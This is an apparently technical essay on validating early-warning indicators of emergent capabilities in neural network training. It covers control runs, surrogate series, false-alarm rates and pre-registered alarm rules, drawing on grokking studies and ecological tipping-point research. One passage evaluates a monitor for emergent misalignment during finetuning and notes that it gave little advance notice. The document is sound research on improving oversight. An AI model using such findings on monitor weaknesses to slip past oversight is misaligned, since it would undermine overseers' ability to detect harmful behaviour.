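Removing the data that teaches the capability often blocks it more reliably. Howe, for example, trained networks on text without repeated sequences, so training did not favor induction heads. Researchers can prevent grokking by shrinking the training set. Ootani trained networks to calculate (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, a task with 10,000 possible questions. All 5 networks grokked when trained on 40% of the questions, 3 of 5 did on 20%, and none of 5 did on 10%. The task stays the same, so an alarm that responds to the task would fire in these controls too.

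If a control run uses a smaller training set for the same number of steps, the network also trains on each example more often. In batches of 16, one pass through 4,000 examples takes 250 steps, while a pass through 1,000 takes about 63, so the control repeats each example four times as often. If the researcher matches the number of passes instead, the control gets a quarter of the steps. The researcher could also keep all 4,000 questions and assign the answers at random. The network then has no general rule to learn, although it may take longer to memorise the answers.

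Changing the architecture can make the capability impossible. Induction heads need two layers, so Howe's one-layer networks could never form them, however long they trained. These controls therefore cannot be censored, and they take little compute to train. But they differ from the other networks in so many ways that the absence of a warning is weak evidence about the indicator, which may give no warning only because the network lacks the part where the signal would appear.

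Architecture can also differ between the two groups by accident. The physicist Ping Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, simulated how disturbances spread through a network's gradients, like a chain of small earthquakes. The indicator, D, measures how the largest chain grows with the size of the network:

largest chain ∝ (number of parameters)^D

D fell from about 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it, but stayed above 1 in the networks that did not grok. After 100 passes through the training data, D was about 1.02 in the networks that grokked and 1.75 in those that did not. Ping Wang presents this gap as an early warning.

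The grokking group contains networks of six chosen widths, while the control group contains every network, of any width, that did not grok within the training budget. The controls are therefore not matched to the grokking group on width, and some might have grokked with more training. The difference in width matters because D is the slope of a line fitted across networks of different sizes, so changing the mix of sizes could change D. A single run also has no D of its own, so someone monitoring one network couldn't use D as an alarm without training several others of different sizes.

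Hard control runs are the most demanding test of an indicator based on a suspected precursor, because the precursor can form in them but the capability cannot. Howe's alarm for induction heads fired in none of 10 ordinary controls but in all 10 hard ones. In Howe's hard controls for grokking on arithmetic, the network had built the relevant internal structure but still could not generalise. These controls showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before grokking, and no indicator could detect the real transitions while keeping false alarms to 5%.

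These controls take more thought than computing time. The researcher needs to know what the precursor does and find something other than the capability that will lead training to produce it. Howe's first two attempts failed, one because the network couldn't learn the artificial language and the other because the language was so rich that induction heads did not form in time.

Researchers should report the false-alarm rate for each kind of control separately. Pooling Howe's 10 ordinary and 10 hard controls would give a rate of 50%, but adding 30 more ordinary controls that raised no alarms would lower it to 20% without improving the indicator.

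### When an indicator detects the intervention

If researchers create controls by changing the training, an indicator may respond to that change rather than to the capability. In Howe's grokking experiments, one indicator seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a pre-registered follow-up it raised false alarms in new blocked runs. Howe found that it had largely been detecting the change to the training.

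Suppose an alarm fires when a network's weights have shrunk to half their original size. A researcher tests it on 12 runs with weight decay, all of which grok, and on 12 without, none of which do. The alarm fires in all of the first group and none of the second, a perfect score. But weight decay shrinks weights whether or not a network is about to grok, so the researcher could get the same score by checking whether weight decay was switched on.

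Separating the two explanations takes four groups of runs:

| | Capability appears | Capability does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay on | Ordinary grokking runs | Runs with too few training examples |
| Weight decay off | The few runs that grok anyway | The usual controls |

An indicator of grokking should fire in the left column, and an indicator of weight decay should fire in the top row. Comparing only ordinary grokking runs with the usual controls can't distinguish the two, because both indicators should fire in the top-left cell and stay silent in the bottom-right.

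The bottom left group is the hardest to fill. At the rate Ootani found without weight decay, a researcher would need about 50 runs to get 10 that grok. But even one such run is useful. In Xu's companion paper, a single run grokked without weight decay, and the gap in strength between two directions of weight change shrank in that run. Weight decay can't explain why the gap shrank, so this run is better evidence that the gap is related to grokking than the 11 runs in which it didn't shrink.

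Other interventions also need a version that leaves the capability intact. A researcher who removes repeated sequences from the training text can remove the same amount of some other pattern in a second set of runs. A researcher who blocks induction heads by removing a layer from a two-layer network can also remove one from a three-layer network, which leaves the two layers that induction heads need. If the harmless change affects the alarm as much as the blocking change does, the alarm is probably detecting the intervention itself rather than the loss of the capability.

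Howe ran a test of this kind on networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. In ordinary runs, the overall size of the weights gave useful warning of grokking. Howe then held the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never generalised. The constrained networks still generalised, but the median warning from weight size fell to zero. A more direct probe of what the network had learned gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, although it was prone to false alarms when controls closely resembled successful runs.

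The same problem may affect the results of Wang and colleagues. They trained networks with eight seeds at each of five weight-decay settings and kept four of the seeds for testing, giving 20 test runs. Five grokked, 12 did not, and the other three were excluded because they generalised early. Four seeds at three settings would give exactly 12 controls, so the controls may all have had different weight decay from most of the grokking runs. If so, the indicator's high score for ranking whole runs could partly reflect differences in weight decay.

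Wang and colleagues checked part of this by adding noise to the weights at different points in training, using only runs with a weight decay of 1. The noise had about three times as much effect when the indicator was high as when it was low. Sorting the same runs by the size of their weights gave the opposite order, so the indicator seems to measure something other than weight size. But the test measured how fragile the network was at that moment, and it doesn't show that a high value predicts grokking.

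### Matching length, schedule and logging

Even a well-chosen control can mislead if it is shorter or longer than the run it is compared with. Suppose an alarm has a 0.1% chance of firing falsely at each check. The chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% over 100 checks and 63% over 1,000. Short controls therefore make an indicator look more reliable than it is, and very long ones make it look less reliable.

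Learning rates also need to match across runs. Many training programs lower the learning rate on a schedule that ends with the run. If the researcher plans 5,000 steps for a control and 10,000 for the other runs, the control's learning rate falls twice as fast. Its weight changes then shrink sooner, and any indicator that depends on them may shrink sooner too. The researcher can avoid this by giving every run the same 10,000-step schedule and ignoring the later part of the control. The learning rate can also affect the warning time. In Howe's induction-head networks, halving it more than doubled the time from alarm to event.

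Logging frequency matters because many alarm rules count measurements instead of steps. Xu's alarm, for example, depends on growth relative to the first three measurements. These cover the first few hundred steps if a run is measured every 100 steps, but the first thousand or more if it is measured every 500. A growing indicator is already higher by then, so it has to grow further to set off the alarm in the less frequently measured run. If the control runs are measured less often, the test will miss some false alarms.

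Ootani recommends giving both groups the same seeds, so that they have the same starting weights, data split and order of examples. In an early comparison, 45% of networks seemed to grok on a graphics processor and 95% on an ordinary processor. When Ootani ran the same 100 seeds on both, 85 networks grokked on the graphics processor and 86 on the ordinary one, so the earlier difference had come from the choice of seeds.

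### Invented event times for controls

Researchers often plot an indicator against the time remaining until the event, so that networks that grok early and late line up. Controls have no event, so they have no natural place on such a plot. Ping Wang, for example, measures time as

t = (epoch − g) ÷ g

where g is the epoch at which the network grokked. On this scale, D crosses 1 close to t = 0. A network that never grokked has no g, so Ping Wang compares the two groups by ordinary epoch instead. On that scale, the average for the grokking networks no longer shows a clear crossing. The main result therefore has no control curve.

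The solution is to give each control an invented event time, drawn at random from the other runs' event times. Suppose three networks grok at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, and an indicator rises by 1 every 1,000 steps in every network, whether or not it groks. On a plot aligned on the event, the average rises from 3.9 at 1,000 steps before grokking to 4.9 at grokking, which looks like a warning. Three controls with the same times as their invented events produce the same curve, so the rise is unrelated to grokking.

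Each control's time should come from runs with a similar setup. If networks with a high learning rate grok sooner, a control with a high learning rate should get its time from that group. Repeating the random draw many times and averaging the results reduces the effect of any one lucky set of times.

Invented times also make false alarms and hits easier to compare, because they give the indicator as much time to fire in control runs as in runs where the capability appears. Suppose the alarm fires at step 5,000 in a control run whose invented event is equally likely to be at step 2,900, 4,400 or 7,500. The alarm is too late to count for the first two times and is a false alarm for the third, so the run counts as one third of a false alarm. But someone monitoring a live run doesn't know when the capability will appear, or whether it will, so the false-alarm rate over the whole run is also worth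 reporting.

### False alarms from gradual change

A set of controls in which nothing much happens can still miss an important source of false alarms. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, tested whether common indicators can tell sudden change from gradual change. They used a model of plants under increasing grazing:

dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + V₀²)

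V is the amount of vegetation, K is the most the land can support, c is the maximum grazing rate, r is the plants' growth rate, and V₀ is the amount of vegetation at which grazing reaches half its maximum. With r and V₀ set to 1, K determines how the vegetation responds as grazing increases. At K = 10, the vegetation collapses at a tipping point. At K = 5.2, it declines sharply but continuously, and at K = 2 it declines smoothly.

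Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the smooth one. The equation shows why. At K = 2, where there is no tipping point, the vegetation falls from 2 to 1 as c goes from 0 to 1, and the time it takes to recover from a small disturbance doubles from 1 to 2 units. With one reading per unit of time, that raises the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.61. The variance also doubles, because under continuous noise it is proportional to the recovery time. Beyond c = 1, the recovery time gets shorter again.

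Kéfi and colleagues conclude that these indicators show that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, but not what kind of change will follow. In Drake and Griffen's water-flea experiment, for example, Boettiger and colleagues point out that the population the food can support shrinks smoothly to zero as food declines. The experiment's controls show that the indicators can separate declining populations from stable ones, but not that the indicators are specific to sudden collapse.

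Some alarms occur even without a loss of stability. Jäger and Füllsack tested 12 simple curves of growth and decay, such as straight lines and exponentials, each with two kinds of random noise. None of them could have a sudden transition, yet variability and autocorrelation both rose in 11 of the 24 combinations.

One of these curves grows as the square of time, from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, with added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Jäger and Füllsack calculated the indicators in windows of 500 steps. The curve is almost flat in the first window, so the standard deviation there is about 0.01 and the autocorrelation is close to zero. In the last window, the curve climbs by nearly 0.1. That climb counts as variation, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.03 and the autocorrelation to about 0.89, although the noise has not changed.

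Subtracting the trend before calculating the indicators removed all 11 false alarms, while rescaling the data removed none. Researchers who look for slowing down in a loss curve should therefore subtract its trend first, although Jäger and Füllsack leave open whether this can also remove genuine warnings.

This doesn't work for indicators such as Xu's commutator defect, where the rise itself is the alarm. Researchers who use them need to include runs in which the network gains the capability gradually, and to report alarms in those runs separately from alarms in runs where the capability never appears. Wang and colleagues left out runs that generalised early. Those runs could have helped show whether their indicator is specific to grokking or responds whenever a network starts to generalise.

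## Using surrogate data when control runs are few or impossible

A company that trains one very large model can't train thirty more to find out how often an alarm fires when no transition is coming. Ecologists who study a single lake or ice core have the same problem, and they often use surrogate series. These are artificial records that keep chosen statistical properties of a real record but contain no approaching transition, so any alarm in them is false. A computer can produce a thousand of them with little computation. Choosing which properties to keep is hard, because a surrogate that lacks some harmless feature of the real record can give the wrong false-alarm rate.

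### From a null hypothesis to a false-alarm rate

The analyst starts with a null hypothesis, a precise description of how the record would behave if no transition were coming. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* gives a common one, in which the record comes from a stationary process (one whose statistical properties stay the same over time) with Gaussian noise, and each value depends linearly on earlier values. A computer generates many series that fit this description, called surrogates, and the analyst applies the same indicator and alarm rule to each. If the alarm fires in 180 of 1,000 surrogates, the estimated false-alarm rate is 18%.

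To get a p-value for a trend, the analyst compares the Kendall's τ of the real record with those of the surrogates:

p = (1 + surrogates with a τ at least as high) ÷ (1 + all surrogates)

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the real record among the possible outcomes, so p can never be zero. With 99 surrogates, the lowest possible p is 0.01. The R toolbox that Dakos and Lahti describe in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions in Time Series* generates 100 surrogates by default, while Rietkerk and colleagues used 1,000.

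Surrogates have to go through every step that the real record went through. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* warns that filling in values between unevenly spaced readings creates autocorrelation. If an analyst fills in only the real record, that alone will make it seem to recover more slowly than the surrogates. An analyst who tries twenty window lengths on the real record and keeps the highest τ must do the same for each surrogate.

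### Why the ordinary significance test fails

Surrogates might seem unnecessary, since most statistics software prints a p-value beside Kendall's τ. But that p-value assumes independent readings. For n independent readings in random order, τ averages zero and has a variance of

2(2n + 5) ÷ 9n(n − 1)

With 200 readings, the standard deviation is 0.048, so a τ of 0.3 is more than six standard deviations above zero and looks overwhelming.

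Successive readings of a training loss or a lake are rarely independent. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring readings is r, and it fades to r², r³ and so on at longer distances. As a standard approximation, n such readings tell us as much about the average as

n(1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. At r = 0.9, 200 readings are worth about 10. At r = 0.5 they are worth 67. The formula is for averages. For estimating a variance, r² replaces r, and the 200 readings at r = 0.9 are worth about 21.

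Chen and colleagues recommend a similar correction for τ, a modified Mann–Kendall test that multiplies the variance of τ by a factor that depends on the autocorrelation of the ranks. For a long series with r = 0.9, the factor is roughly 19. This raises the standard deviation in the example from 0.048 to 0.21, and chance alone would produce a τ of 0.3 or more about 7% of the time.

Sliding windows add a second source of correlation. A record of 200 readings has 101 windows of 100 readings, and each window shares 99 readings with the next. Only the first and last windows share no readings, so the analyst has 101 values of the indicator but only two separate stretches of data. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* points out that under the ordinary test, any large enough data set will give a significant result whether or not there is a warning.

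Moving the window further each time reduces the overlap between successive windows. Chen and colleagues tried this with windows of 120 readings. The ordinary test understated the spread of τ when the window moved 10 or 20 readings at a time, but was about right at 50 or 100. The modified test was accurate with the large overlaps too, which helps with live monitoring, where moving the window in big jumps delays the alarm.

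The modified test needs only one record and no surrogates. However, it works only for Kendall's τ, so an alarm rule such as "2.5 times baseline" still needs another way to estimate its false-alarm rate.

### What each kind of surrogate keeps

| Method | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled points | Every value in the record | The order, and with it all autocorrelation and trends |
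| Phase randomisation | The variance and autocorrelation of the record as a whole | Any change in them over time |
| Fitted autoregressive model | The autocorrelation and variance that the model captures | Whatever the model leaves out, such as trends and outliers |
| Simulation from a fitted stable model | The assumed mechanism of the system | Any approach to a transition |
| Shifted event times | The whole indicator record, including its trends | The link between the indicator and the event |
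| Shuffled labels | The network's internal activity | The link between that activity and the classes |

Shuffling the data points is the easiest way to make surrogate data, but usually the least suitable. A slowly varying record has long swings that can be mistaken for trends. Shuffling removes these swings, so using shuffled copies can make the false-alarm rate look too low.

Phase randomisation avoids this. A Fourier transform rewrites the record as a sum of waves, each with a size and a starting position, or phase. The analyst keeps the sizes, draws new phases at random and adds the waves up again. Keeping the sizes preserves the autocorrelation. If the swings in the real record grew towards the end, the new phases spread them over the surrogate's whole length, which makes it a suitable comparison in a test for rising variance.

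Phase randomisation also tends to give the values a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* describes a version for other distributions, which converts the record to Gaussian values in the same rank order before randomising the phases. The Fourier transform also treats the record as a loop, so a loss that starts at 4 and ends at 0.5 has a jump where the ends meet. Phase randomisation turns that jump into fluctuations that the real record never had. *Surrogate time series* (Schreiber and Schmitz, 2000) discusses such effects under the name "periodicity artefacts".

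An autoregressive model predicts each reading from earlier ones. The simplest, AR(1), multiplies the last reading by a constant and adds noise. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, point out that AR(1) can't represent the oscillations that come before some kinds of transition. A model that uses the last two readings can, so it would be better for an indicator based on oscillations in the training loss. An AR(1) model fitted to a loss that falls throughout training will also have a constant close to 1, and its surrogates may wander so widely that a real warning would not stand out.

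Swapping event times among runs leaves the indicator data unchanged. Suppose four runs with the same settings raise alarms at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, and gain the capability at steps 3,000, 4,100, 4,900 and 6,000, respectively. Only one of the 24 ways to assign the event times puts them in the same order as the alarms, so p = 1/24, or about 0.04. In Xu's bracket-matching experiment, all three alarms came at step 200, so swapping the event times changes nothing and p = 1.

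The method also works on one run with repeated alarms. If an alarm fires ten times in 10,000 steps and each alarm counts as a warning for the next 500 steps, the warnings can cover half the run, so an event at a random step has up to a 50% chance of falling within 500 steps after an alarm. Shifting event times can't give a false-alarm rate for runs without the capability, though, because it only uses runs that have it.

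Shuffling labels suits indicators that measure how well a network separates classes. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, treats a network's internal response to each picture as a point in space, so pictures of cats form one cloud and pictures of dogs another. The indicator measures how much the clouds overlap. To find the overlap expected by chance, Majhi pools the points, reassigns the labels "cat" and "dog" at random 199 times and measures the overlap each time. On 500 data sets with no real difference between the classes, tests at the 5% level gave false positives 4.4% of the time in one direction and 6.4% in the other, close to the intended 5%.

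### Detection rates in the best case

Most surrogates give only a false-alarm rate. Simulating from a fitted model can also give a detection rate if the analyst fits a second model in which a transition is approaching. Boettiger and Hastings did this in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*.

The standard equation for a system near this kind of tipping point is

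dx/dt = a − x²

The system has a stable resting state at x = √a. Small disturbances there die away at a rate of 2√a, so recovery slows as a falls, and the resting state disappears when a reaches zero. In one model, a changes steadily (a = a₀ + mt, with m negative if the system is approaching the tipping point), while in the other, a stays constant and the system is stable. Both models include random noise.

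Boettiger and Hastings fitted both models to each record by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed record most probable. Their indicator compares the two fits:

D = 2 × (log-likelihood of the changing model − log-likelihood of the stable model)

The changing model has an extra parameter, so it always fits at least as well, and D tends to be above zero even for a stable system. To find out how large D gets by chance, they simulated 500 series from the fitted stable model and refitted both models to each one. They did the same with 500 series from the changing model to find out how large D gets before a transition. For comparison, they tested the usual trend in variance on simulated series from both models.

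| Record | Readings | Detected by variance, at 5% false alarms | Detected by likelihood, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, at a high detection rate | False alarms from likelihood, at a high detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Laboratory water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice-core climate record | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

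With 500 series, a rate near 5% is uncertain by about one percentage point, so variance did no better than a random alarm on the water fleas and the ice core. The likelihood method separated the two sets of ice-core series perfectly, so the series contained enough information to tell them apart, but the trend in variance did not detect it. For the water fleas, even the likelihood method found only about a third of the approaching transitions, which suggests that 16 readings are too few.

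The likelihood method isn't always better. In the simulated population, it had a large advantage at a 5% false-alarm rate, but when the threshold was low enough to catch most transitions, it raised slightly more false alarms than variance did.

These are best cases, as Boettiger and Hastings say. The simulated series come from the same two models that the likelihood method fits, and those models also match the assumptions behind rising variance. A real system might follow neither model. The 100% for the ice core means that the two models' outputs are easy to tell apart, not that the method would detect every real climate shift. The assumed strength of the approach to a transition may also be too high, because it comes from records that Boettiger and Hastings already associated with a transition, and they picked this water-flea population because its variance rose.

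A poor result in a best-case test is still useful. If an indicator can't detect a transition in data built to suit it, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a real training run.

### Trends that come from the training itself

Training logs contain many trends unrelated to an approaching capability. For example, many training runs start with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually. Suppose it rises in a straight line from zero over the first 1,000 steps, and the indicator is the size of each weight change, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate. If the analyst takes the baseline at step 100, the indicator will be about 2.5 times that baseline at step 250, whatever the network is learning. An alarm set at that level would fire in every run. Stationary surrogate data have no warm-up, so the alarm would fire much less often on them, and the analyst would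 wrongly conclude that the alarm in the real run was significant.

*Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) explains that when a record's properties change over time, a test may reject a stationary null hypothesis only because of that change.

Rietkerk and colleagues show how easily records made of noise can produce false alarms. In one record, the readings become about 20 times denser towards the end, and the analyst fills the gaps by interpolation. Its variance rises significantly (p < 0.01) when tested against phase-randomised surrogates. Another record imitates an ice core that registers melting only above freezing point. The underlying temperature climbs in the second half, and the record's variance and autocorrelation both rise significantly. Something similar could happen in a training log if the program starts recording more often,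 or if a test score stays at zero until the network gets whole answers right.

Some of this is easy to fix. The analyst can generate complete surrogates, then thin them out and interpolate them in the same way as the real record. Trends in the system itself are harder to handle. One approach in the 2011 paper divides the record into stretches that are roughly stationary, makes a surrogate of each and joins them together. But if the variance rises from one stretch to the next, it rises in the surrogate as well, so a real warning based on rising variance would not stand out.

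*Constrained randomization of time series data* (Schreiber, 1998) describes a method that offers more control. It rearranges the values of a record until they match a chosen list of properties, which can include changes over time. An analyst could keep the trend due to the learning rate and leave out any other rise. To do this, the analyst must know how the learning rate alone affects the indicator, and it may not be possible to work that out from the record of a single run.

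In Majhi's image classifiers, the overlap between classes fell mostly in the first eight epochs (passes through the training data), then fell again by a smaller amount late in training. Majhi trained more networks with different learning-rate schedules. When the learning rate fell smoothly to the end, the second drop came between epochs 50 and 70. When the learning rate was cut sharply at epochs 40 and 60, most of the second drop came between epochs 40 and 50. With a constant learning rate, there was no clear late drop. The effect was small and was not statistically significant after a stricter correction for multiple tests, but someone watching a single run could easily have taken the late drop for the first sign of a new capability.

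### The grokking correlation that mostly disappeared

Majhi's first set of tests also contained a larger mistake. The overlap measure had units of length, so it grew when the network's internal activity spread out and shrank when the activity contracted. In the first epoch of training, the overlap expected by chance grew twentyfold. All 1,125 significant changes in that epoch were therefore increases in overlap, even though the classes were separating relative to chance. Across all of training, 5,633 of 12,375 tests were significant before Majhi divided the measure by the scale of the activity, and 2,707 were significant afterwards.

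The same mistake exaggerated a correlation in a study of grokking. Majhi trained a small network on addition modulo 97 with three seeds and a weight decay of 1, plus a control without weight decay that never generalised. Every 100 steps, Majhi compared the change in class overlap with the change in accuracy on unseen sums. The correlation was −0.80, meaning that overlap fell as accuracy rose. But weight decay was also shrinking the network's activity during this period, which reduced the measured overlap. With the corrected measure, the correlation weakened to −0.33, and the shared variation (the square of the correlation) dropped from 64% to 11%.

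Some of the remaining correlation may be real. The correlation changed sign when Majhi regrouped the classes at random, and there was no such relationship in the control. The reported p-value of 0.03 was calculated as if 42 successive intervals from three runs were independent. If both quantities had an autocorrelation of 0.5, the 42 intervals would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones, and p would be about 0.1. Majhi mentions the autocorrelation and does not count the result as a finding.

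Majhi also checked whether changes in overlap came before or after changes in accuracy and found no significant correlation at any delay, so overlap would not be an early warning in any case.

Scrambling the record in time would probably not have exposed the mistake. It would have shown, correctly, that a correlation of −0.80 is very unlikely to arise by chance, because overlap and accuracy did change together. The control run would not have helped much either, since it had no weight decay to shrink its activity. Shuffling the labels works better because it preserves the scale of the activity, so the average overlap across the shuffles shows how much of a change comes from scale alone.

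### Surrogates compared with real controls

Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods against real controls in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*. They analysed an experiment on eight populations of water fleas exposed to a gut parasite. Four stayed at 10°C, too cold for an epidemic. The other four warmed by half a degree every 15 days and reached the epidemic threshold of 12°C on day 60. The experimenters checked 12 animals from each population for infection every third day.

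Jarvis-Cross and colleagues measured the trend in variance up to day 60 and tested it in four ways: against AR(1) surrogates, against a version of AR(1) that produces whole numbers of infected animals, with the modified Mann–Kendall test, and against randomly resampled readings. The table shows the number of populations with p at or below 0.05.

| Test | Controls with a significant rise | Warmed populations with a significant rise |
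|---|---|---|
| AR(1) surrogates | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| AR(1) surrogates with whole numbers | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Modified Mann–Kendall test | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Resampled readings | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All four tests together | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

If the false-alarm rate were 5%, two or more false alarms in four controls would happen only about 1.4% of the time, yet three of the four tests each gave two. Requiring all four tests to agree still left one control with a false alarm, because the tests share a weakness. In the two controls that set off false alarms, the samples contained no infected animals for the first 20 days and then switched between none and one or two, so the variance rose from zero. A stationary surrogate spreads those few infected animals over the whole record, so it tends not to reproduce that rise.

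Four controls are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but variance also performed poorly as a warning sign in simulations of the same experiment. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues simulated 1,000 constant and 1,000 warmed populations, and the two sets of variance trends overlapped by more than 90%.

A surrogate can only rule out the explanation it was built to represent, so a trend that is significant against it can still be a poor warning. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) found trends typical of slowing down in the temperature of honeybee hives, but these trends did little to separate the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. In an example that Rietkerk and colleagues calculated from their model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a τ of 0.3 was significant against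 a stationary process, but about five times as likely before a smooth decline as before a tipping point.

For neural networks, the clearest example is the difference between shuffling labels after training and training on shuffled labels. Majhi trained an image classifier on random labels until it had memorised 99.99% of them. Its accuracy on new images was 9.95%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Yet the label-shuffling test found significant separation between all 45 pairs of classes in the training images at the last stage of the network. The separation was real, but treating it as a sign of generalisation would have raised a false alarm. Showing this required a real training run on random labels.

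Surrogates are more useful for checking the analysis. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) tested its procedure on artificial series with a slowing recovery, to see whether it could detect that signal, and on series whose recovery rate stayed fixed. An analyst could do the same with a training log by adding an artificial warning of known size. If the added warning doesn't trigger the alarm, the absence of an alarm on the real run is very weak evidence that there was no warning to detect.

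If the null model fits the record, surrogates can therefore replace the many repeat runs needed to see how far chance alone moves an indicator. Real control runs are still needed to show what the indicator does when a network trains normally but never gains the capability. Even a few such runs can expose a bad surrogate. If the surrogates give a false-alarm rate of 5% but the alarm fires in two of three real controls, the surrogates are almost certainly wrong, since that would happen less than 1% of the time. If the alarm fires in none of the three, that is much weaker evidence that the surrogates are right, since even with a true false-alarm rate of 50% it would happen one time in eight.

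## Fixing the event, the alarm rule and the threshold in advance

A false-alarm rate from control runs or surrogates applies only to the exact rule that produced it. If analysts can change the event criterion, the window or the threshold after seeing which networks gained the capability, they will tend to keep whichever version did best. The usual safeguard is pre-registration, in which researchers publish a dated record of the rule and the analysis before the test data exist or before they see them.

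### Deciding when the capability has appeared

A later event date gives the same alarm a longer lead time. Xu's early-warning paper dates the event in two ways. In the main analysis, a network has grokked once its test accuracy has been at least 98% at three evaluations in a row. In a later analysis of the attention weights, the event is the first step at which accuracy reaches 95%. Both analyses use the same alarm rule, and they share six runs, three on Dyck at a learning rate of 0.001 and three on SCAN at 0.0001.

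| Task and seed | Alarm | First reaches 95% | Holds 98% | Lead to 95% | Lead to held 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 | 400 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 | 800 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

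For Dyck seed 42, the lead is 2,700 steps if the event is accuracy holding at 98%, and 400 steps if it is accuracy reaching 95%. This choice also changes the order of the runs. Seed 2024 is the slowest Dyck network to hold 98%, but it reaches 95% before seed 137.

This comparison assumes that both analyses describe the same runs, which is very likely. The seeds, learning rates and weight decay match, the alarm steps are identical in all six runs, and Xu reports reusing the earlier commutator defect measurements in the later analysis. However, Xu does not state that the accuracy figures come from the same runs, and retraining from the same seed can change the result. When Xu retrained SCAN seed 2024 to save checkpoints more often, its grokking step moved from 2,500 to 3,000. A 500-step shift is too small to explain the differences in the table, which range from 2,300 to 6,500 steps.

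One Dyck run at a learning rate of 0.01 removes the doubt, because both dates come from the same accuracy curve. Accuracy first crossed 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but the network didn't hold that level for three evaluations until step 11,900. The alarm therefore has a lead of 11,000 steps under the sustained rule. Under a first-crossing rule, its lead is zero and it would count as a miss.

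Xu uses the sustained rule because accuracy swings so much at this learning rate. Each of the three runs crossed the 98% line between 80 and 87 times. But three evaluations in a row above the line is a weak test of stability for such a network. If each evaluation had an independent 50% chance of being above the line, a streak of three would take 14 evaluations on average.

A registration also has to state which evaluation in the streak counts as the date of the event. If evaluations are 100 steps apart, using the third instead of the first moves the event 200 steps later, which is as long as the total lead in one of Xu's Dyck runs.

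The right definition depends on what the warning is for. If the concern is whether a model can do something dangerous at all, researchers should use the first crossing, because a model that has the capability only some of the time can still use it. A sustained criterion is better for finding out when a model becomes dependable. Researchers can register one definition for the main result and report the other beside it.

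The event should also be defined by an absolute score. Howe at first dated events to the step where a run reached 50% of its own maximum score, and this failed twice because of outliers. If a run levels off at 10, the event is dated to when the score reaches 5. A single late spike to 24 would raise that level to 12, which the run might reach only during the spike. Nobody could apply this rule while monitoring a live run either, since the maximum isn't known until the end.

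### Turning readings into an alarm

Smoothing can let an alarm depend on readings taken after it was supposedly raised. A moving average centred on step 3,000 with a width of 1,000 steps includes readings up to step 3,500, so nobody could have calculated it at step 3,000. The average should include only the current reading and earlier ones. If the rule requires several high readings in a row, the alarm step is the step of the last one, because a live monitor couldn't raise the alarm sooner.

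The baseline period limits how early an alarm can come. The rule in *ILDR* uses a baseline from step 3,000. In that study, one network triggered the alarm at step 3,200 and grokked at step 3,600. A network that grokked at step 2,500 would have no baseline until after the event. Counting that run as a miss rather than excluding it would lower the detection rate, so the registration should state how such runs will be treated.

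Researchers also need to decide how to treat late alarms. Wang and colleagues report a median lead of 1,068 steps for the four alarms that came before grokking. In the fifth grokking run, the alarm came after grokking, and including that run reduces the median to 574 steps.

The definition of a false alarm can matter just as much. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly outside that task. The event is the point where the measured rate of misaligned behaviour reaches 6%. The main analysis counts an alarm as false if the rate is still below 6% at the checkpoint where the alarm is raised, even if it reaches 6% soon afterwards. This gives five false alarms, a rate of 2.0%. All five came before their run first reached 6%, so scoring whole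 runs would count them as early warnings and give no false alarms. Under either definition, the monitor gave little notice. Among the runs with both an alarm and an event, 4 alarms came before the event, 16 at the event and 4 after it.

The rule for excluding runs should also be fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues excluded runs that generalised early, but chose the cut-off after seeing when each run generalised. The early and late groups were clearly separate, so the exact cut-off probably made little difference. In a study without such a gap, an analyst could choose a cut-off that removes inconvenient runs.

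### How choosing afterwards inflates success

A few reasonable options quickly multiply. Three of the grokking studies date the event differently: *ILDR* uses the first evaluation above 95%, Xu uses 98% for three evaluations, and Wang and colleagues use the first crossing of 99%. Wang and colleagues also tried three window lengths (250, 500 and 1,000 steps), alarm thresholds at 5, 10 and 20 times the baseline, rules that need one high window or two in a row, and four kinds of network output to monitor. An analyst can then include or leave out late alarms, and include or leave out runs that generalised early. That makes

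3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 864

possible analyses of one set of runs.

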